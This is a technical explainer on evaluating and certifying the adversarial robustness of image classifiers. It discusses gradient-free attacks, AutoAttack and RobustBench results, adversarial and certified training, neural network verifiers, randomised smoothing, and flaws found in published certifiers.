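Gradient-free search takes a lot of computation on images because each random vector carries little information about thousands of coordinates. Uesato and colleagues measured how much it takes on ResNet-50, an undefended ImageNet classifier with 75% accuracy. They attacked 100 images with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 and at most 300 steps. ZOO, another gradient-free attack, changes one coordinate at a time.

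| Finite-difference estimates per step | Accuracy under SPSA | Accuracy under ZOO |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 10% |

The network was the same in every row, and SPSA eventually fooled it on every image. A tester who ran only the version of ZOO that used the least computation would have reported a robust accuracy of 72% for a network with no robustness on these images.

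### The defences that failed in 2018

In February 2018, Uesato and colleagues applied these methods to published defences that had looked strong in their original evaluations. They used 1,000 random test images for each defence except PixelDefend, for which they could test only 100.

| Defence | Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
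| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | just under 47% |

(The paper's text gives 10% for PixelDefend and 1% for random resizing, where its table has "under".)

PixelDefend alters each image before classification to make it more probable under a model of ordinary images. It does this through a long series of small adjustments, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing when backpropagated through them. SPSA avoided this problem because it uses only the final scores. However, each evaluation had to repeat all the adjustments, which made the attack very slow, and Uesato and colleagues warn that a longer search might find still more errors.

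JPEG compression discards fine detail in an image and involves rounding, which blocks gradients as it did in the toy network. SPSA broke this defence too.

The guided denoiser is a network that cleans an image before passing it to a classifier. It won a 2017 competition in which attackers didn't know which defence they faced. Its designers had tested it with a transfer attack, which builds adversarial images for the classifier alone and then submits them to the denoiser and classifier together. These images may not fool the combination, even if it has adversarial examples of its own. The denoiser has a usable gradient, so Uesato and colleagues treated the two networks as one and ran ordinary PGD on it. Accuracy fell to 0%, so they didn't need a gradient-free search.

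Random resizing randomly changes the size and position of each image, so an attacker can't know exactly what the classifier will receive. Its designers tested it by attacking the average of 21 fixed arrangements. Uesato and colleagues instead drew new random arrangements at each step, which lowered the average margin over all possible arrangements.

They also attacked a detector that flags improbable images. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary images, the detector caught 99.7% of adversarial images from standard PGD. When the attack also searched for images that the detector scored as probable, the detector caught none.

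Adversarial training, which trains a network on the images that an attack finds, was the exception. The network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA found errors that PGD had missed on only 0.2% of the images. If the network had merely masked its gradients, SPSA should have found many more. Uesato and colleagues still called this evidence "far from conclusive", because two searches can miss the same errors.

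Later results support their reading. In 2019, Gowal and colleagues used the MultiTargeted attack to lower the measured adversarial accuracy of a published CIFAR-10 network of the same type, by Madry and others, to 44.03%. RobustBench gave almost the same figure for that network, 44.04%, in April 2026, after seven years of new attacks.

### A standard test

Uesato and colleagues note that Athalye and others reached similar conclusions at about the same time and showed that many defences contained parts that merely masked gradients. Both groups designed attacks around the weaknesses of each defence. Such adaptive attacks are the most informative kind, but they take a lot of expert time, and two research groups may design attacks of different strength, so their results can be hard to compare.

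AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs the same four attacks on every classifier and needs no tuning by the tester. *LipShiFT* (2025), which used it to test a new type of classifier, lists the four:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size and raises the cross-entropy.
- APGD-DLR works in the same way but with a loss based on differences between scores, which doesn't change if the network multiplies all its scores by a constant.
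- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

RobustBench ranks classifiers by this test. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules would exclude the rounded toy network, random resizing and PixelDefend respectively. The guided denoiser would qualify, but ordinary PGD breaks it. RobustBench argues on its website that these restrictions allow a standard test to estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks. It also accepts results from stronger attacks and publishes the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure.

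For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best entry in April 2026 was a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, with 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images and 73.71% under attack. Its developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. In late 2020, the highest accuracy under attack was 65.87%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same network first.

The highest AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench for ImageNet at 4/255 is 62.12%, according to Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026). The classifier, a Swin-L network with an added component called MeanSparse, has 78.80% accuracy on ordinary images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher figure outside the ranking, 71.0% under AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ distance, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. Bunzel found no RobustBench entry newer than 2024, so the ranking may not include the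 best current classifiers.

### How far the standard attacks fall short

PGD alone still overstates robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results under both attacks for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, using the same 1,000 images and a limit of 4/255.

| Network | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
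|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The difference ranges from 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points, so a tester can't correct a PGD result by subtracting a fixed amount. These four networks keep the same ranking, but two networks a few points apart under PGD could easily swap ranks.

AutoAttack has the same problem on a smaller scale, and RobustBench's own records for CIFAR-10 are the best evidence of it:

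| Classifier | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| The same network with a neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| DenseNet-121 with k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of a network's internal values from their averages, which makes parts of the calculation flat. It seemed to improve the best network's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.57 points. Under APGD with BPDA, which works around the flat parts, the modified network was 0.61 points less accurate than the original. RobustBench shows the same pattern for CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes. MeanSparse raised a network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the stronger attack reduced it to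 42.25%. Bunzel's ImageNet figure of 62.12% is also for a network with MeanSparse and comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may be a point or two too high.

The neural ODE block, which calculates its output by solving a differential equation, seemed to add 4.70 points, but a transfer attack from the original network removed this gain. Transfer attacks had been far too weak against the guided denoiser, so no type of attack is reliably weaker. The k-Winners-Take-All network, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, lost more than half its apparent robustness when testers restarted the Square attack 30 times.

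For conventional networks, the error seems much smaller. RobustBench lists eleven whose developers had also run MultiTargeted, which lowered their accuracy by between 0.01 and 0.13 points. Readers can therefore trust the ranking more for conventional networks than for those with unusual components that interfere with gradients. That trust still depends on which attacks people have tried. For most entries the two figures are equal, which may only mean that nobody has reported a stronger attack.

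Shortening the tests adds further error. To save compute, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ran only three of the four attacks, and only on a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about 0.5% above RobustBench's. Using fewer images can move measured accuracy in either direction, but leaving out an attack can only raise it.

### Training against an attack

Adversarial training looks for weights θ with a low adversarial risk instead of a low average loss:

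$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x)}\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

According to Gowal and colleagues, Madry and others gave the method this form in 2017. For each batch of training images, an attack searches for the worst neighbour of every image under the current weights. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those neighbours.

The inner maximum is out of reach here too, so training actually minimises the surrogate risk. Rearranging the definition of obscurity gives

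$$R_{\varepsilon,A}(f_\theta)=R_\varepsilon(f_\theta)-\text{Obscurity}(f_\theta,A).$$

Training can therefore succeed either by lowering the adversarial risk, which is the aim, or by raising the obscurity, which leaves the errors in place but makes them harder for this attack to find. The objective does not favour the first over the second. A weak attack used in evaluation gives a misleading figure for an existing network, but one used in training can also produce a network that is vulnerable to other attacks.

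A one-step attack shows how this happens. Suppose the margin is 1 at the original image, falls to −1 halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood and returns to 1 at the edge. A single step of length ε passes over the dip and ends where the prediction is correct, whereas an attack with several smaller steps would stop inside the dip. Training against the one-step attack does not penalize the dip, and may even create one.

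Uesato and colleagues cite a finding by Tramèr and others that one-step training leads to gradient masking unless the attack starts from a random point. A random start is not always enough. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-100 at four radii. One method, N-FGSM, adds random noise to the image and then takes a single step. At the smallest radius, the network trained with N-FGSM had 22.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 23.78% of a network trained with ten-step PGD. At the largest radius, it had 0.00%, a collapse called catastrophic overfitting, while the network trained with PGD had 4.13%. N-FGSM with an added penalty designed to prevent this collapse had 3.46%.

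Developers accept the risk because strong attacks are slow. Ten-step PGD needs ten gradient calculations before each adjustment of the weights, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. But the training attack can be weaker than the one in the final test. The four ImageNet networks in Reznik and colleagues' comparison trained against only three-step PGD, and the best still had 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Gradient-free search would be orders of magnitude slower than PGD. If only such a slow search can find a network's errors, adversarial training can't remove them in a reasonable time, which is one reason Uesato and colleagues want classifiers to be transparent.

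Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the highest loss at any nearby input, so a network can't lower its training loss just by making bad inputs harder to find. RobustBench lists one small CIFAR-10 network trained this way. Its accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack and provably at least 32.24%, so no future attack can lower it by more than 0.4 points. Its accuracy on ordinary images is only 44.73%.

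## Proving that no nearby input fails

An attack that finds nothing leaves open whether another search would have found an error. A certificate settles the question for one neighbourhood, including all the points that nobody tried. Most certificates rest on a number m̲ that the margin can't fall below anywhere in the neighbourhood:

$$M(x',y)\ \ge\ \underline{m}(x,y)\qquad\text{for every }x'\in N_\varepsilon(x).$$

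If m̲ is positive, the correct class has the highest score throughout. The same number limits the loss. With C classes, the cross-entropy in the neighbourhood is at most

$$\log\!\big(1+(C-1)\,e^{-\underline{m}}\big),$$

and the 0–1 loss is 0 if m̲ is positive and at most 1 otherwise. The average of these limits over D is an upper bound on the adversarial risk, which now lies between two quantities that a tester can estimate:

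$$R_{\varepsilon,A}(f)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ \overline{R}_\varepsilon(f).$$

Under the 0–1 loss, certified accuracy is one minus the upper bound. An input without a certificate counts as an error in this bound even if no nearby input fails, so a poor proof method makes a classifier look worse than it is. Proofs normally cover the full ball of radius ε, so they also hold for neighbourhoods restricted to the support.

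### Interval bounds

The simplest way to find m̲ is interval bound propagation (IBP). It works through the network layer by layer and calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for each unit. Suppose the inputs to a layer with weights W and biases b lie within r of the centre μ, where r has one entry per input. The layer's outputs then have centre and radius

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

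where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the method simply applies it to both ends of each interval.

Take the toy network again, with the input (1, 0) and its margin of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1.

1. The first coordinate lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the second between −ε and ε.
2. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ therefore lie between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε.
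3. For ε up to 0.5, neither interval contains negative numbers, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
4. Adding the two lower ends and subtracting 1 gives a margin of at least 1 − 4ε.

This bound is positive only for ε below 0.25, although the earlier hand calculation gave a lowest margin of 1 − 2ε and a safe radius of 0.5. The first unit is lowest when x₂ = −ε and the second when x₂ = ε. The interval method bounds each unit separately, so it combines these two minima even though no single input gives both.

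On the three test inputs (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0) with ε = 0.4, IBP certifies only the first, and PGD finds an error near the third. The adversarial risk on this test set is therefore at least 1/3 and at most 2/3, and only a better attack or proof for (1, 0) can narrow that range.

IBP needs only about twice the computation of an ordinary pass through the network. But each layer starts from intervals that may already be too wide, and in a deep network the excess can grow until the final bound is useless.

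### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of shared inputs by bounding each unit with a linear function instead of a number. Let z be the value that enters a ReLU, and suppose the verifier, the program that looks for a proof, knows that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit is active throughout and its output is exactly z. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and two straight lines enclose its output:

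$$\lambda z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

The verifier replaces each ReLU with whichever of these lines gives the lower margin, which leaves a linear function of the input. The minimum of this function over an ℓ∞ neighbourhood is easy to find, because each coordinate can move separately to the end of its range that lowers the function. CROWN is a well-known method of this kind, and its successor α-CROWN adjusts the slopes λ to make the final bound as high as possible.

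For the input (1, 0), both hidden units stay active up to ε = 0.5, so linear relaxation needs no enclosing lines. The two x₂ terms in the margin cancel, which the interval method could not account for, and the bound equals the exact minimum margin, 1 − 2ε. Linear relaxation therefore also certifies (1, 0) at ε = 0.4, which makes the adversarial risk over the three test inputs exactly 1/3.

Unstable units make the bound loose again. Suppose instead that the input is (0, 0) and that the negative class is correct throughout its neighbourhood. The margin is now 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With ε = 0.4, the value z entering each unit ranges from −0.8 to 0.8, so each output is at most z/2 + 0.4. The sum of the two outputs is at most x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 1.2, so the margin is at least −0.2. IBP gives an even lower bound of −0.6. Neither method can certify the input, even though it is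 safe.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can remove the looseness by splitting the problem into cases. In each case it assumes that a particular unit is active or that it is inactive, so it no longer needs the two lines for that unit. For the input (0, 0) with ε = 0.4, this takes two splits:

1. If the first unit is inactive, it contributes 0 and the second contributes at most 0.8. The margin is at least 0.2, which settles this case.
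2. If the first unit is active, it contributes x₁ + x₂. With the upper line for the second unit, the total can still reach 1.2, and the bound remains at −0.2. The verifier has to split on the second unit too.
3. If both units are active, the total is 2x₁, which is at most 0.8. The margin is at least 0.2.
4. If the first is active and the second inactive, the total is x₁ + x₂, again at most 0.8. The margin is at least 0.2.

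Every input in the neighbourhood falls into one of the three settled cases, so the prediction is correct throughout. With ε = 0.6, the lowest margin in the case where both units are active is −0.2, at the point (0.6, 0). The network actually misclassifies that point, so the verifier would return it as a counterexample. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, so with enough time it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

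Exact verification can be slow because k unstable units can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. Good bounds settle many of them early, as the first case above shows, but Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also give a fast way to solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

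One of these problems is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or not b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network can add up such units to count the failed clauses, and further units can reject inputs other than 0 and 1. Proving that the count never reaches zero then proves that no choice of values satisfies every clause.

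*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a benchmark built in this way from 100 random lists with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven competing programs solved all 100, while another solved only 18. NP-hardness concerns the networks of each size that are hardest to verify, so a particular network may be much easier.

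### What verifiers can handle

The competition's results are the best public record of what such programs can do. In 2025 it had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and 9 in an extended one. All programs ran on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150 and a timeout scored nothing. The organisers then rescaled each benchmark so that its best program received 100, so the highest possible total for the regular track was 1,600.

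| Program | Score | Properties reported as proven | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 |

The winning program combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best programs are converging on this design.

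Small networks have become much easier to verify. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Checking each of its 186 properties originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three programs each proved or disproved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per property.

Image classifiers are harder to verify. One benchmark tests two CIFAR-100 networks, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, on 100 images each. Within 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 100 of the 200 cases robust and found counterexamples for 29, leaving 71 undecided. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images that plain CROWN could certify, so these figures aren't certified accuracies. For transformers, which use more complicated nonlinear functions than ReLU, the designers cut the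 networks to about 70,000 parameters and the radius to 1/255.

NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, with 190 of the 200 cases reported as proven. But α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 cases, so at least 19 cases must appear in both lists, and NNV's results for those cases are wrong if the counterexamples are valid. NNV includes a statistical method that offers only probabilistic guarantees, which might explain the conflict, but the competition report doesn't list the method used for each result.

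### Training networks that can be verified

A verifier can fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the teacher networks from which they trained their certified students. They tested the first 10 images for each of five teachers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and verified none. The sample is small, and some of the images cannot be certified because the teacher misclassifies them or an attack succeeds. But the teachers' accuracies under AutoAttack, which range from 33.16% to 98.97%, suggest that about 34 of the 50 images should have withstood attack, including nearly all of the MNIST images.

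Certified training therefore aims for networks with bounds that are easy to prove. The basic version calculates m̲ with IBP for each training image and minimises the corresponding upper bound on the cross-entropy. Networks trained with tighter linear relaxations consistently turn out worse than those trained with IBP. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and others, who found that tighter bounds make the training loss less continuous and harder to optimise. Developers therefore usually train with IBP and save the tighter bounds for the final verification.

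IBP on its own restrains a network so strongly that its ordinary accuracy suffers. Recent methods mix the upper bound with the loss on images from an attack. The one that Melis and colleagues propose, AD-CERT, minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

P stands for a network's output probabilities, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities for an attacked image are from the teacher's for the original. The weight α sets the balance, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.5 for a radius of 8/255 and 0.01 for 2/255. The radius starts at zero and grows during the first part of training.

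The table compares AD-CERT's CIFAR-10 results with those of IBP alone, MTL-IBP (which mixes IBP and ordinary PGD training), and SortNet (which has a different architecture).

| Method | Ordinary accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
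| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

Mixing attacked images into IBP training adds about nine points of certified accuracy at radius 2/255, but only about half a point at 8/255. The smaller gain is uncertain because the standard deviation across three MTL-IBP training runs was 0.90 points. SortNet is clearly ahead at 8/255 but far behind at 2/255.

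For the AD-CERT student at 8/255, the attack and the proofs together leave little doubt about the adversarial risk. Melis and colleagues first discarded the images that the network misclassified, then ran AutoAttack on the rest. If the attack failed, they tried IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN and finally branch and bound, moving on only when the cheaper method found no proof. The 10,000 test images divide as follows:

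| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 4,631 |
| Misclassified under attack | 1,700 |
| No error found and no certificate | 85 |
| Certified | 3,584 |

Accuracy under attack is 36.69% and certified accuracy is 35.84%, so the adversarial risk on this test set under the 0–1 loss is between 63.31% and 64.16%. Future attacks or proofs could only narrow this range. Verification took about ten hours on part of one graphics processor. It took about three days for the network at 2/255.

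The teacher had 73.55% accuracy on ordinary images and 41.99% under attack, so its adversarial risk is at least 58.01%. The verifier gave no useful upper bound on that risk. The teacher is probably more robust than the student, since AutoAttack would have to overstate the teacher's accuracy by more than five points for the student to be better, but a developer who requires proof would still have to choose the student.

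A wide gap between attack and proof results can also make it impossible to rank two networks. In a controlled comparison at 2/255, Melis and colleagues trained one student with AD-CERT and one with CC-DIST, a method that copies the teacher's internal values instead of its output probabilities. Robust accuracy is between 65.20% (certified) and 68.38% (under attack) for the AD-CERT student, and between 59.80% and 69.97% for the CC-DIST student. These ranges overlap, so either network could have the lower adversarial risk.

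All of these networks are far behind the best uncertified ones. The top network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking has 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with SortNet's certified 40.39%. Even if AutoAttack's estimate were 30 points too high, the uncertified network would still have the lower adversarial risk, though nobody has proved that it does.

### Lipschitz certificates

SortNet is built from functions that are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ distance, so moving the input by at most ε changes each class score by at most ε. The correct class's lead over any other class can therefore shrink by at most 2ε. A lead above 2ε is a certificate that no input within ε is misclassified, and checking it takes a single ordinary pass through the network.

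The same idea works for other networks if someone can limit how fast the margin changes. Let L be a number such that the margin never changes by more than L times the ℓ2 distance between two inputs. The prediction is then constant within a radius of

$$\frac{M(x,y)}{L}.$$

With several wrong classes, each can have its own L, and the smallest of the resulting radii counts.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, derive L for ReLU networks from their weights. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the stretching factors of successive layers multiply. For classes j and i in a network with matrices W₁ to Wₙ,

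$$L_{i,j}=\|W_n[j]-W_n[i]\|_2\prod_{k=1}^{n-1}\|W_k\|_{\text{op}},$$

where Wₙ[j] is the row of the last matrix that gives the score of class j.

In the toy network, the first matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and multiplies the length of every vector by √2. The last layer's row is (1, 1) for the positive class and (0, 0) for the negative class, so their difference has length √2. L is the product of these two factors, which is 2. The input (1, 0) has a margin of 1, so its ℓ2 radius is 0.5. This radius is exact because the network makes errors just beyond (0.5, 0).

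In larger networks the product is usually far too high, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same input change as much as it can. The directions of greatest stretching rarely line up so well from layer to layer. Developers therefore have to keep L small, either during training or, as in SortNet, through the network's design. They need to calculate L only once, and each new certificate then takes almost no computation, whereas branch and bound starts afresh for each image.

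### Randomised smoothing

The methods so far have to analyse the inside of the network. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its usual form in 2019, needs only the predictions. It starts from any base classifier f and builds a new classifier g, which returns the class that f predicts most often when random noise is added to the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\delta)=c\big].$$

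The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let p be a lower bound on the probability of the most likely class, and suppose that it exceeds one half. In the simplified form of the theorem, g then makes the same prediction for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

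To see where the formula comes from, suppose f predicts the top class on one side of a flat boundary and another class on the other side. If x is on the top-class side at distance t from the boundary, the noisy input stays on that side with probability Φ(t/σ). Setting this equal to p gives t = σΦ⁻¹(p). Moving x by t straight toward the boundary makes the two classes equally likely, and moving it any further changes the prediction of g. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other base classifier with the same p makes the prediction of g change at a smaller distance.

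Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so a tester estimates it from samples. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and a confidence of 99.9%. Establishing p = 0.9 at that confidence requires f to give the same class for about 9,100 of the copies. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so up to about ten in 10,000 certificates might be invalid.

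The sampling also limits the radius. Even if f assigns the same class to all 10,000 copies, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993. Φ⁻¹ of that value is about 3.2, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ. A larger σ allows a larger radius, but it also hides more of the image and makes f less accurate.

Sun and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a system that Carlini and others had built from existing parts. In this system, a diffusion model removes most of the noise and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The first three rows of the table give the system's certified accuracy at five ℓ2 radii.

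| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% |

The zeros appear where the radius exceeds 3.2σ. The last row is for Sun and colleagues' own method, which picks one of the three noise levels for each image and further trains the classifier on the chosen levels. Varying the noise level σ could invalidate the proof, because a neighbour of x might get a different σ and so be classified by a different smoothed classifier. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate still holds if σ is the same throughout the certified region. To ensure this, they predict σ with a second smoothed classifier that has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller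 of the two, and the error probabilities of the two certificates add up. Certifying an image takes 22.58 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 14.07 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

They present the method as strong at both small and large radii. It beats the previous variable-noise method at most radii, with a certified accuracy of 45.27% against 39.15% at a radius of 0.5, for example. But in the same table, a fixed noise level of σ = 0.5 has higher certified accuracy at every radius up to 1.25, without the extra training. The variable level is an improvement mainly for someone who also needs certificates at radii that σ = 0.5 can't reach.

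Smoothing works on much larger networks than exact verification does. On ImageNet, the classifier had 305 million parameters and the diffusion model had 552 million. With the noise level fixed at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 64.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that radius guarantees robustness to an ℓ∞ change of only about a third of one 8-bit step.

The certificate also applies only to g. The base classifier f may still fail after a tiny change to an image for which g has a certificate, so a developer who deploys f alone gets no protection. Deploying g means running f on many noisy copies of each input and taking a vote, which takes more computation and has a small chance of returning the wrong class.

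### When the software breaks the guarantee

A theorem about a network protects its users only if the program that applies the theorem is correct. The proofs above treat all numbers as exact, but networks usually run with 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. For the toy input (1, 0) with ε = 0.49999999, the exact lowest margin is 0.00000002, which is positive but smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1, so rounding could turn it into a tie or an error. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) showed that an attacker can search for such cases and find misclassified inputs where a complete verifier had reported none.

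Rounding also affected the results of the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another, so they scored the regular track twice. Under the strict rule, a counterexample had to break the property on the organisers' own machines, and the programs had 62 wrong or unsupported results in total. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, they accepted more counterexamples, and the total rose to 495. SobolBox accounts for 437 of these, and its developer describes its positive results as "high-confidence but unsound" because they come from sampling. The counts for other programs rose too, from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. Only α,β-CROWN and nnenum had none under either rule. A verifier can guard against rounding errors by always rounding its bounds in the unfavourable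 direction, although this makes them slightly looser.

Ordinary programming mistakes can do far more damage. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in a published Lipschitz certifier by Leino and others.

The most serious flaw affected the calculation of L for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. These changes cancel out because ReLU(z/2) is half of ReLU(z), so the predictions and the true L stay the same. But the certifier computed a very small L and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%. Someone could publish such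 a network, and users who checked it with the certifier would wrongly conclude that it was robust.

Another mistake was in the final comparison. The certifier accepted any output in which all the scores were equal, although a tie has a margin of 0 and the slightest change can break it. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input with all scores at zero, and the certifier will then certify it at any radius. This attack worked on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The third mistake was in rounding, which made the program calculate L as exactly 0 for networks with tiny weights. An L of 0 would make every radius infinite.

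The certifier also estimated operator norms with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large, even if the code has no bugs.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The certifier uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers and a method that never underestimates the operator norms. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Some rounding problems also remain, because the proof assumes that the network calculates with exact numbers, while the network in use still rounds.

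## What certificates at tested points say about other inputs

Even a certificate from a perfect verifier covers only the neighbourhood of the tested input. Averaging the results over many inputs gives an upper bound on the adversarial risk, but not on the worst-case risk. The certified bound and the worst-case risk are both at least as large as the adversarial risk, but either can be larger than the other. For the classifier with an isolated cluster of errors, a perfect verifier would give an upper bound of one in a million, while the worst-case risk is 1.

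The certified bound does limit how common high losses can be. Suppose a share q of all inputs have a neighbour with a loss of at least L. Those inputs alone contribute at least qL to the adversarial risk, so

$$q\ \le\ \frac{\overline{R}_\varepsilon(f)}{L}.$$

If the bound is 0.1, at most one input in 10,000 can have a nearby point where the loss reaches 1,000. But the bound doesn't identify those inputs or limit L.

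Researchers have tried to draw conclusions about untested inputs by inferring a rate for the whole population, covering the input space, certifying each new input when it arrives, or proving a property of the entire domain.

### Inferring a rate for the population

The student network that Melis and colleagues trained for a radius of 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 65.08%, or 6,508 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If the test images are independent draws from D, the usual 95% interval for the population rate is

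$$0.6508\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6508\cdot 0.3492}{10{,}000}}\ \approx\ 65.1\%\pm 0.9\ \text{points}.$$

The fraction of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies within a time limit estimates how often both will happen for a new input under the same limit. This estimate assumes that new inputs follow the same distribution as the test images. It also assumes that the developer chose the network without looking at these test results, because picking the best of several networks on the same images favours one that scored well by chance.

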